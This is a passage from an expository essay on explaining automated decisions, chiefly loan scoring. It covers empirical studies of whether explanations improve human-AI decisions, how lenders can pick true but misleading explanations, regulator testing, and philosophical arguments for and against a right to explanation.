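The main difficulty with asking only for a justification is that the justification often depends on what caused the decision. Babic and colleagues' own examples show this. They imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as white ones. They say the policy might be justified if the white patients were sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital was failing to detect illness in Black patients. Finding out which of these happened requires an explanation. They also suggest that race should never enter into decisions about transplants. Nobody can tell whether a system follows that rule without knowing what information it uses.

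Babic and colleagues note that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal judge, however good the trial judge's written reasons were. A forbidden input in a bank's model would matter in the same way, and the bank is much less likely to discover one if it doesn't look for the causes of the model's decisions.

A letter justifying a refusal could meet all of Górski's requirements and still mislead the applicant. Suppose a model refuses someone a loan because of their address, but the letter says that their income of £30,000 is too low. If the lender approves people on £30,000 who live in richer areas, it doesn't apply that ground to everyone, and the letter conceals the real one. If £30,000 really is too low for the loan, as in an ordinary refusal, a defender of justification could say that the cause matters less, because the applicant has lost nothing they were entitled to. Górski suggests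 that language models, backed by logical rules, might one day draft these letters, which would make plausible ones very easy to produce.

Babic and colleagues admit that decision-makers can invent justifications or use them to placate people. They reply that a stated justification at least gives others something to scrutinise. That is true, but to scrutinise the claim "we refused you because of your income", a person needs evidence about what the model did.

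Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that we can't call an action justified without knowing why somebody did it, but that we rarely need every detail. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want the two or three considerations that persuaded most councillors. Scans of the councillors' brains would give a more complete explanation but a much less useful one. Zerilli therefore asks for a brief explanation that lets people predict what the system will do in other cases. Those predictions help check whether the explanation is honest, since factors that really produced a decision should produce the same decision again.

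He illustrates this with a simplified tool for predicting reoffending. Suppose it rates offenders as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, if they have too many previous offences, or if they have behaved badly. Anyone who knows these rules can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 will be rated low-risk. They can also ask whether the rules are acceptable. If the tool counted a prisoner's Hispanic heritage against them, that alone would be grounds to challenge the rating.

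Zerilli says that such explanations only make it possible to assess a decision. Whether the decision is good depends on the standards of the field, such as prudent lending or fair sentencing. He also accepts that people need more detail when a short explanation predicts badly, when a system malfunctions, or when a correlation makes no sense to anyone.

This is a sensible middle position, but successful prediction is weaker evidence than it seems. Zerilli considers a model that uses age and criminal history, both correlated with race, and an explanation that cites race. He calls the explanation partly misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. But when a decision has to be justified, using race directly and using something correlated with it are different faults with different remedies. The same problem arises with the loan formula. "The lender refuses people from very poor neighbourhoods"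 usually predicts the decision correctly, yet income alone decides the score. To expose the mistake, someone has to test a case where neighbourhood and income would lead to different decisions, such as a person from a very poor neighbourhood who earns £45,000, and so scores 0.5 and gets the loan.

### When several firms hold the evidence

Several companies often share the work behind a decision, unlike the single lender discussed so far, which could in principle answer for everything. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, 2026) describes automated decisions as chains of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions that different companies control. The company that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. It may log what it sent to an outside service and what came back, but not which version of the model was running or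 which settings applied.

Suppose the lender buys its scores from a supplier and sets only the cut-off of −0.5. In July the supplier updates the average income in its formula from £40,000 to £41,000. For an applicant who earns £35,500, the score changes as follows:

- June: (35,500 − 40,000) / 10,000 = −0.45, so the lender approves the loan.
- August: (35,500 − 41,000) / 10,000 = −0.55, so the lender refuses it.

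The lender's log contains the income and both scores, but nothing about the update. The lender's staff can tell the applicant that the score was too low in August, but not why the same application would have succeeded in June. They also can't say whether the change was reasonable, because the supplier made it and knows the reasons. If the supplier took the new average from a richer group of people, the lender may never find out.

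Suppliers also have reasons to withhold information. Strandburg reports that many public bodies buy their tools from outside firms under confidentiality agreements, which can keep even the buyer from learning how developers built them. This secrecy removes much of the benefit of requiring people to explain their choices. It also separates the data scientists from the people who understand lending or child welfare, although each group needs the other's knowledge to make good choices.

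Buyers can remedy part of this by insisting on version numbers, change logs and access to the supplier's documentation before they sign. Kroll's argument applies to them too, because a bank that buys a score has decided that the score is fit for use. If the bank can't find out what it bought, or when the score changed, it had poor grounds for that decision.

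## Who should receive the explanation, and does it help them?

A bank that buys its scores from a supplier needs to know how the model works before it signs the contract. Its loan officers need something to tell applicants, and applicants who are refused want to know why. One explanation is unlikely to serve all of these people. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that nobody should call a system interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguish six roles people can have in relation to a system, using a loan application as one example. The last column lists typical questions for each role.

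| Role | In the loan case | A likely question |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | the people who built the model, at the lender or a supplier | Which applicants does the model get wrong, and how can we fix it? |
| Operators | staff who enter applications and talk to applicants | Did I enter the right facts, and what can I tell this person? |
| Executors | senior staff who decide how to use the score | Do we make good loans if we refuse everyone below −0.5? |
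| Decision-subjects | the applicant | Why did the lender refuse me, and what would change its mind? |
| Data-subjects | past applicants whose records trained the model | What does my record do to other people's scores? |
| Examiners | a financial regulator or ombudsman | Does the lender treat some groups worse than others? |

Data-subjects are easy to overlook because they never see the system's outputs. Suppose the lender calculated that 1,000 past applicants had an average income of £40,000, and one who earned £90,000 asks it to delete her record. The average falls by about £50, but only if the lender recalculates it. Tomsett and colleagues point out that deleting data often doesn't change a model until someone retrains it, and that people may want to know this before they request deletion.

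It isn't always clear who has which role. In a medical example, Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient was the executor. The doctor acts on the system's advice and is responsible for the treatment, but the patient chooses whether to have it. The answer matters because a patient who makes the final choice needs to know how reliable the advice is, as well as why the doctor gave it.

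*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises schemes of this kind for being too coarse and for treating roles as fixed. Such schemes also tend to confuse what people know with what they need. For example, designers may assume that only engineers want details about individual inputs, but an auditor with no training in machine learning might want them too. An applicant's needs can also change within a week, as when someone who was only curious about a decision decides to file a formal complaint. A lender can reasonably use a person's role as a first guess about what they want to know, but still has to ask them.

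### From a method to a result

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) describes how an explanation could help someone in any role. A method produces information that helps a person understand the system, and that understanding helps satisfy something the person wants. For example, a counterfactual method produces the figure of £35,000, from which the applicant can predict that £34,000 would not have been enough. This satisfies the applicant if they wanted to know how far short they fell.

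According to Langer and colleagues, a desire, such as wanting a system to be fair, can be satisfied in two ways. It is *substantially* satisfied if the system is fair, and *epistemically* satisfied if the person can tell whether it is. Explanations mostly contribute to epistemic satisfaction. An applicant who learns that a lender's system marks down people from poor neighbourhoods has good grounds for judging whether it is fair, but the system remains unfair until someone changes it.

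The process can fail at any step, for instance because the information is wrong. In an experiment with 136 participants, *Imperfections of XAI* (2025) found that incorrect explanations affected how much people relied on an AI system and how well the people and the system performed together.

People may also fail to understand correct information. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, stress that understanding depends on what the recipient already knows. Technical detail can help an experienced developer but confuse a novice, and people under time pressure may take in very little. Recipients also need different kinds of understanding. Someone who knows that flipping a switch turns on a lamp understands enough to use it, but an electrician has to know about the circuit. Most loan applicants are like the lamp user, and most model developers are like the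 electrician.

Even when an explanation helps people understand a system, it may not achieve what they or the deployer wanted. Suppose a hospital explains its diagnostic system so that doctors will trust it. The doctors learn that the system does badly on blurred scans, and trust it less. The explanation has helped the doctors, who now know when to be careful, but it has not achieved the hospital's purpose.

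An explanation can also help one party and hurt another. In an earlier study by Langer and others, people who received more information about an automated system for selecting job candidates found it more transparent but were less willing to accept it. A regulator might welcome both effects, but the lower acceptance would worry an employer.

Langer and colleagues found more than 100 publications that call explanations essential to satisfying one or more of these wants. Most simply asserted it. Of the 29 they list as linking explanations to finding and fixing bugs, 26 contained no empirical test.

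### People who decide with a model's help

Since then, researchers have run many more experiments, most of them on people who see a model's advice and then decide for themselves. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories and the researchers knew the right answers. People who received a model's advice with an explanation did much better than people who had no help, but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone, so most of the benefit came from the advice.

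Haag measures these differences with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. The advantage was 0.52 over people with no help and 0.09 over people with unexplained advice. For example, if people with unexplained advice classified 70% of cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an advantage of 0.09 would bring the average to 70.9%.

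Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The advantage of adding explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall advantage fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

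This largely confirms an earlier result from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, a person and an AI system working together did better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide up the work.

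Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think that conclusion is premature. They reexamined the same studies and found that participants had typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Explanations were associated with better results in those conditions and worse results in the rest.

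| Comparison | Source | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Person with AI against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, with explanations but no feedback | Berger and colleagues | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
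| The same, with explanations and feedback | Berger and colleagues | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The idea behind the last two rows is plausible. An explanation gives people clues about when a model is likely to be wrong, but they can't learn what the clues mean unless they find out when it was wrong. The evidence is still thin, though. The last row is based on 24 results, its interval includes zero, and no study in the set compared people who got feedback with otherwise identical people who didn't. Studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, although the pattern remained when Berger and colleagues accounted for several of these differences.

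If they are right, explanations are less likely to help loan officers. A loan officer learns that an approval was a mistake only months or years later, when the borrower stops paying, and never learns that a refusal was a mistake. Berger and colleagues note that slow or patchy feedback makes learning difficult. So loan officers work in conditions much closer to those of the experiments in which explanations went with worse results. A doctor who gets a biopsy result within days is better placed to learn from an explanation, at least for the patients who have a biopsy.

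### Why explanations add so little

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports studies on three datasets in which people did a task with help from a system about as accurate as they were. People and system together did better than either alone, but adding explanations didn't improve the results further. One possible reason is that explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

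Those effects could cancel out. Suppose a loan officer and a model disagree about 20 applications, and each is right about ten of them. Without explanations, the officer defers to the model in seven of the ten cases where it is right and three of the ten where it is wrong, which makes 7 + 7 = 14 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer defers in nine of the cases where the model is right and five of those where it is wrong. That makes 9 + 5 = 14 correct decisions, so the officer defers more often but is no more accurate.

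To do better, the officer has to know when to defer to the system, and Vaccaro and colleagues show how much this depends on the person's own skill. They describe experiments in which one team used the same design for several tasks, with a system that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the system. People looking for fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with it, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on their own opinion. Across all the experiments they examined, the person and the AI together did better than the better of the two alone when that was the person (g = 0.46), and worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54).

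This is a problem for anyone who hopes explanations will let people supervise very accurate models. As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where people have been worst at deciding when to overrule them.

A clearer model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. They varied how many inputs the model used and whether participants could see its workings. In the first experiment, participants practised on ten New York apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more.

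People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow those estimates more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded them. Similarly, an officer at the lender who is busy following the arithmetic from an income of £3,000 to a score of −3.7 may not stop to ask whether the applicant really earns £3,000.

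The result counts against treating understanding as a stand-in for good decisions. The clear model would have looked better in a study that tested only whether people could predict a model's output, and worse in one that tested only whether they caught its mistakes.

Some kinds of explanation may work better than others. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment that compared two kinds on two tasks, one using tables of personal data and the other using text. One group saw which inputs had most influenced the model, and another saw similar examples from the data. Only the examples improved people's overall performance. A loan officer, for instance, might see whether two past borrowers with similar finances repaid their loans, and compare them with the current applicant.

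Haag's results don't support a general rule, however. Across the studies, the benefit over unexplained advice was 0.11 for methods that highlight influential inputs, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences were not statistically significant. Haag suggests that the benefit depends on how well an explanation fits the task. A counterfactual shows what would have to change, which is useful for planning but may not help someone who has to classify a case quickly. This is reasonable and consistent with the view that an explanation's value depends on its purpose. But the meta-analysis didn't measure fit, so it can't show that better-fitting explanations would have worked.

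### Engineers looking for faults

Engineers have some advantages over loan officers. They can run a model as often as they like, change it, and see what happens, so they get feedback that participants in most experiments did not. Engineers and the people who supply their explanations also usually share the goal of a model that works.

People who receive explanations don't all need the same one. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, studied people who work on interpretability in industry and distinguished model builders, model breakers and model consumers. Their needs varied as a project moved from planning a model to building and using it. Colleagues also had to negotiate what counted as an interpretable model.

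Explanations have helped engineers find some faults. LIME showed that the classifier treated the word "Posting" as a sign of atheism, and a readable model revealed the problem with asthma patients. In both cases somebody recognised that a relationship made no sense, which takes knowledge of the subject as well as the model.

But an explanation can also look normal when the model is useless. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy. They then trained the same type of classifier on data with randomly assigned diagnoses, so there was nothing to learn. They applied a Shapley-value method to both and found the two sets of explanations hard to tell apart.

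An engineer would discover the second classifier's problem at once by testing its accuracy on new patients. That test reveals when a model has learned nothing, but it may miss a model that has learned the wrong thing, as the pneumonia model did. An explanation may reveal such a mistake if the mistake is strange enough for somebody to notice.

### What the applicant gets out of it

Success is harder to define for decision-subjects. Researchers can score a loan officer's decisions, but the applicant doesn't make the decision. Researchers have therefore often asked people whether a decision seems fair or whether they trust the system.

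Who should receive an explanation, and whether it helps them, depends on how the decision turned out for them. Langer and colleagues cite a study by René Kizilcec in which an explanation affected how fair people thought the outcome was only when it wasn't what they had expected. More generally, they report, understanding a decision can make it seem fairer to people it hurt, but may make little difference to people it benefited. This suggests that a lender should put most of its effort into explaining refusals. It also suggests that a survey of all the lender's customers could miss the benefit of explanations, because most of the people it approved may not care about them.

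An explanation can also make people feel that a decision is fair without helping them judge whether it is. Imagine two lenders that refuse an applicant who earns £35,000. One refuses everybody on that income, and the other refuses only those from poor areas. Both write, "Your application would have succeeded with an income of £40,000." If the letter makes both refusals seem fairer, it has wrongly reassured the second lender's applicants. A useful explanation would raise people's opinion of the first lender and lower their opinion of the second. To find out whether an explanation does this, researchers have to test it on unfair decisions as well as fair ones.

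Trials of explanations also need the right comparison group. A letter might improve people's opinion of a lender because of what they learn from it, or merely because the lender bothered to write. A trial that compares a real explanation only with silence can't distinguish the two. It also needs a group that receives what psychologists call a "placebic" explanation, which has the form of a reason but carries no information, like the bank's statement that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'". If applicants are as satisfied with that as with the figure of £40,000, their satisfaction doesn't show that the content helped them.

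Satisfaction, trust, understanding and good decisions are separate results, and a deployer can report whichever suits it. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 user studies and sorted their measures into six dimensions. A lender that wants to show its letters work could report that applicants found them satisfying. An applicant would probably learn more from a test of whether people who read the letters could spot a wrong income on their file or predict how the lender would treat someone else.

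### When the explainer has something to hide

The hypothetical lender that marks down poor areas could send a misleading letter without writing anything false. Bordt and colleagues think this is a general problem. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the explanation to be as informative as possible, from adversarial ones, where its giver and recipient have opposed interests. Debugging and scientific research are usually cooperative. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender.

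The loan formula needs only a small change to show how this works. Suppose the lender now takes neighbourhood wealth into account, with a quarter of the weight it gives to income:

score = income + 0.25 × neighbourhood

Both inputs are in standard deviations from the average, and the cut-off is still −0.5. An applicant earns £35,000, which is −0.5, and lives in an area with a wealth of −2. The score is

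−0.5 + 0.25 × (−2) = −1

so the lender refuses the loan. It can now choose between two counterfactual explanations:

- With an income of £40,000, the score would have been 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the lender would have approved the loan.
- With the same income in an average neighbourhood, the score would have been −0.5 + 0 = −0.5, and the lender would have approved the loan.

Both explanations are true, and each gives the smallest change to one input that would have changed the decision. But the second could prompt a complaint about discrimination, so the lender sends the first.

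Feature attribution gives the lender a similar choice. Compared with the average applicant, whose inputs are both 0, this applicant lost 0.5 points for income and 0.5 for the neighbourhood. The lender might prefer a comparison with people from the same area whose loans it approved. Suppose they earn £45,000 on average, an input of +0.5. Their average score is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the applicant is one point behind. Income accounts for −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 of the difference, and the neighbourhood accounts for 0 because everyone in the comparison shares it. The lender can truthfully report that income explains the entire difference between this applicant and successful ones from the same area.

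Real models offer many more choices. In a standard German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual. They note that the explainer controls the method, its settings, the data it uses for comparison, and the exact form of the model.

The last of these is the hardest to police. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their explanations could differ even when their predictions agreed. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. A lender with several equally accurate models can therefore pick the one whose explanations cause the least trouble. It doesn't have to tamper with anything, and an outsider would struggle to show that it should have picked a different model.

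Bordt and colleagues conclude that when interests conflict, post hoc explanations are at best trivial and at worst harmful, because they make a decision look objective. They add that a complicated model's output has no single true reason that an honest explainer could report instead.

A regulator could remove most of these choices by requiring every lender to use the same method and to compare each applicant with all applicants, which would put the neighbourhood back into the explanation above. This would help, and Bordt and colleagues accept that some methods and settings are plainly unreasonable. But the lender would still choose the model, and a standard method would still give different results for different models.

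Another reply is that the interests are only partly opposed. A lender benefits if refused applicants correct mistakes in their records or pay off debts and come back as better customers, so it has a motive to give honest advice about those things, but not to reveal that it penalises poor areas. The lender could therefore be reliable on one point and evasive on another in the same explanation. A cooperative setting can also become adversarial. A hospital and its patient both want the right diagnosis, but their interests conflict if the diagnosis is wrong and the patient sues.

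Bordt and colleagues argue that an explainer has a reason to be truthful if it will deal with the same person again, because lies tend to be discovered eventually and destroy trust. But most applicants deal with a lender only once or twice and can't check what it tells them.

### An examiner instead of the applicant?

A regulator is harder to mislead because it deals with the lender repeatedly and can compare many cases. Bordt and colleagues think a regulator should not rely on the lender's explanations at all. It must be able to submit applications to the model and see the results to check whether those explanations are accurate, and if it can do that, it might as well test the model directly.

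The revised loan formula shows how effective this can be. An examiner who has never seen it submits the same application with different addresses and looks for the lowest income that the lender accepts:

| Neighbourhood wealth | Lowest income accepted |
|---|---|
| −2 | £40,000 |
| 0 | £35,000 |
| +2 | £30,000 |

People in the poorest areas have to earn £10,000 more than people in the richest. The lender's choice of explanation can't hide this.

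Each row of the table is also a kind of counterfactual explanation, which undermines the claim that explanations become useless. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this objection, saying that an examiner's tests may well resemble explanation methods and that what matters is who designs and runs them. This seems right, and it makes their conclusion narrower than it first appears. The lender's own explanations are poor evidence against the lender, but the same techniques can be useful to an examiner, especially when a model has hundreds of inputs and nobody knows which to test.

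Bordt and colleagues say that nobody has established which legal requirements an examiner can test just by submitting cases. An examiner with full access to the code and training data could do much more, but checking a large team's work might take more staff and money than a regulator has. Tomsett and colleagues say that anyone who investigates a past decision needs the system to respond as it did at the time. If the supplier has since updated the average income in the formula, the examiner may test the new version and miss a fault in the one that made the decision. Lenders would have to keep old versions, which could be expensive for models that change continually.

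Using a simple model from the start would remove some of these problems. Anyone who reads the formula above can see that the neighbourhood counts. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to misrepresent, but they knew of no research testing this in adversarial settings. The lender could still send its carefully chosen letter to applicants who never see the formula.

An examiner can't replace the applicant either. The examiner can use test applications to learn how the model treats a person who earns £35,000, but not whether this applicant really earns that. Like the benefits claimant, the applicant may be the only person who could notice a wrong figure, and can do so only if the lender discloses it.

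## Why would a person be owed an explanation?

A lender could let applicants check their recorded income by sending them a copy of their file, without explaining how it reached its decision. Whether it also owes them that explanation is a moral question, and the answer depends on what the explanation would do for them.

Suppose a lender uses a complex model to decide 10,000 loan applications a year. An independent auditor has found that the model predicts repayment as well as any other, and that it makes mistakes equally often for men and women and for people from rich and poor areas. Everyone the lender refuses gets the same letter: "We are unable to offer you a loan." The lender gives no reasons and answers no questions. Has it wronged anyone?

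### Three reasons to want an explanation

Selbst and Barocas sort the reasons people give for wanting explanations into three kinds. One is that explanation is valuable in itself, because it respects a person's dignity and autonomy. Selbst and Barocas connect this view with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest Josef K., and eventually execute him, without ever telling him the charge. They also cite Tom Tyler, whose research found that people may accept a proceeding as fair even when they lose, if they are treated with respect.

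On this view, the lender that gave no explanation wronged everyone it refused, including people who would never have repaid. Respect might require explaining the whole formula, giving the main factor, or just sending a courteous letter. Selbst and Barocas note that the view gives little guidance about which of these is owed, or how much accuracy to give up to provide it. The view does at least rule out a comforting falsehood, since deceiving people is disrespectful.

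Other people want explanations that help them get a better result next time. The lender would then have to explain only how its decision depends on things the applicant can change. Selbst and Barocas think this aim is worthwhile but limited. These explanations teach people the rules of the game "so they can play it better", but don't address whether the rules are any good. They also shift responsibility for bad results from the people who designed the system to the people it turns down.

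The remaining reason is that an explanation lets people judge the basis of a decision. To make that possible, the lender would have to reveal the rules its model applies to everyone. The legal scholar Pauline Kim points out that people can't discuss whether a model's grounds are acceptable until they know those grounds.

Selbst and Barocas agree, but they observe that such discussions usually rely on intuition. LIME showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. Anyone could see that this was a mistake and explain it with a story, such as that wolves tend to live in snowy places. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and a similar story would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

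Intuition is even less help with findings that are just strange. Kim cites a study in which employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company thought this showed that they were informed consumers, but it may have been a coincidence. The computer scientists whom Selbst and Barocas discuss would keep such a pattern unless it looked obviously wrong. Kim would forbid using it if it disadvantaged a protected group and nobody could make sense of it. As with the bonus for applying on a Tuesday, knowing the rule isn't enough to judge it. So if the explanation is meant to help people evaluate the rules, the lender has to explain why it adopted them as well as what they are.

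### A right to plan and to object

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, combines planning and evaluation in a single argument:

1. A right limits what decision-makers may do. It has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and have a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.
2. People have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to influence the rules that govern them, plan so as to meet those rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected.
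3. This interest is especially important when people can't avoid an institution that has power over them.
4. Opaque rules and models threaten it.
5. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
6. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
7. Therefore, people have a right to explanation from such institutions.

Josef K. has none of the abilities in the second step. Some teachers in Washington, D.C., didn't have them either. In 2009 the city introduced a model called IMPACT to rate teachers and help decide whom to fire, and dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they were fired. The abilities also support one another, since it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for something if nobody will correct a mistake at the end.

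The third step covers private companies as well as governments. Vredenburgh counts an institution as non-voluntary if it distributes goods that justice is concerned with, because people would lose too much by avoiding it. Her argument also applies to decisions made without computers, such as those of Kafka's officials.

Each ability requires a different kind of explanation. To plan, people need to know the rules and what generally causes the outcome that the rules are meant to reward. A lender might say that it gives a lot of weight to debt, and that people who pay off their debts become more likely to repay a new loan. A counterfactual such as "an income of £35,000 would have been enough" describes only the model. Vredenburgh prefers the causal advice partly because people who follow it become better borrowers and don't just raise their scores. To object to a decision or influence the rules,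 people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it.

The fifth step is directly relevant to the silent lender, whose defenders could say that the audit already protects its applicants. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who in 2012 and 2013 applied for a number of low-skilled jobs that required personality tests. Every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm, so it may seem that one piece of evidence, his score, was enough for the complaint.

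Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them for a low credit score probably won't know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. They need to hear the employer's reason before they can see what is wrong with it.

The main difficulty is cost, because a personal explanation for every applicant could be very expensive, while a general one may be too vague to help anyone. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts who can help them use the description. Welfare caseworkers in Indiana used to give this kind of help. After the state automated its system, people received notices of a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which paper or signature was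 missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

She illustrates the value of general rules with an Australian system that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided each person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $26,000, all of it in 13 fortnights, and claimed benefits in the other 13. The system would assume they had earned $1,000 every fortnight, and might demand repayment for fortnights when they had earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

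The example works because the claimants already knew what they had earned and when. A loan applicant whose file contains two transposed digits can't discover the error from the lender's rules. So the right to an explanation would also have to cover the facts the lender used, which Vredenburgh's description of that right leaves out.

Some models may be too complex for any simple rule to describe accurately. Vredenburgh thinks the right to an explanation forbids using these models when a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, and those people have no chance to learn how to meet the rules. A rougher explanation may be enough when the decision distributes a benefit, and people have no right to one when the stakes are low.

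On this account, a lender that doesn't explain its decisions wrongs even the applicants it was right to refuse, because they can't tell what to change or whether to object. Its duty to explain would be weaker if banks used different scoring models, because any one bank's rules would then have less effect on an applicant's life.

### Trust and power

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on informed consent. People give companies their data before anyone knows all the uses the companies will find for it, so Kim and Routledge treat consent as an assurance of trust that covers what the parties couldn't foresee. They argue that the reasons for requiring informed consent therefore already include a right to an explanation afterwards. Some critics conclude from the unforeseen uses that informed consent is dead, but Kim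 and Routledge think this follows only if consent has to settle everything at the start. In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, Routledge calls the right to an explanation an ethical obligation, regardless of its effect on profits.

If trust is the reason a person is owed an explanation, the company has to explain what it did with that person's data. That could matter to people the company made no decision about, such as past borrowers whose records it used to train the model. This reason is less help to people who never agreed to anything, such as defendants whose risk a court calculates. On this view, the silent lender's applicants would also have a stronger complaint if the lender had searched their social media posts than if it had used only the income they wrote on the form, which they expected it to use.

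Seth Lazar points out that automated systems already have power over what people may know, what they may have and what options they will get. As *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises his view, whoever designs and deploys these systems must give the public enough reasons for a reasonable person to work out whether this power is legitimate.

This duty is to the political community, which includes people who will never apply for a loan. The community needs an account of the system as a whole, including its rules, the reasons for them and the authority of those who made them, so a private letter to one applicant can't fulfil the duty. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* concludes that nobody needs to be able to analyse every output, as long as the framework governing the system is public and ordinary people can understand the reasons for it.

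The silent lender could meet this demand by publishing its lending standards, its reasons for them and the auditor's report, and still keep sending the same one-sentence letter. It is also doubtful whether a small lender with many competitors governs anyone. The argument is more convincing for a benefits office, or for a credit agency whose scores nearly every bank uses.

### Could anyone supply these explanations?

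In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) accepts that explanations would be valuable because they could help people judge whether a system is fair, protect their autonomy and recognise harm to society. But a right has to justify the burden it places on others, and she doubts that anyone can provide explanations that serve all these purposes.

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a mortgage because they lack a long history of borrowing. The applicant now knows what made a difference to the decision, but may still wonder why it did. A long history might show that a person handles credit responsibly, or it might just be more common among people who are well off, in which case the bank's rule could entrench inequality. To tell which, the applicant needs a reason of the kind people give for their own actions.

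Taylor sees several obstacles to explaining automated decisions. With a complex model, it may be impossible to find out even what made the difference to a decision. She also thinks it is misguided to ask a model for its reasons, like asking a cloud why it rained on you. Finally, full explanations would require banks, hospitals and police forces to disclose far more than anyone demanded of a bank manager.

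Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their results. If a lending model consistently favours the rich, that is enough to condemn it, however it works internally. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what misogynists think. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would serve the purposes explanations were meant to serve, and says that a developed proposal would have to show this.

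The comparison with a cloud fits the model but not the bank, because the bank's staff chose to use people's borrowing histories and can say what they hoped to learn from them. Taylor notes that companies often keep such reasons secret. This secrecy is not evidence against a duty to explain, because companies can choose to disclose their reasons and the duty would require them to.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, also reject the right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They argue against several versions of it, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on the idea that public power needs reasons the public can accept. They accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes. According to a summary by MINT, a research group both belong to, they object that a general right is often unnecessary,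 unfeasible or badly targeted.

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) make the narrower charge that when people ask why a model refused them, methods such as LIME describe a simplified imitation of the model instead. In their main example, a law school selects students with a neural network that uses undergraduate grades and admission test scores. The school explains rejections with a straight-line approximation of the network. For applicants near the average, the line almost matches the network. But someone with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires at least 3.4.

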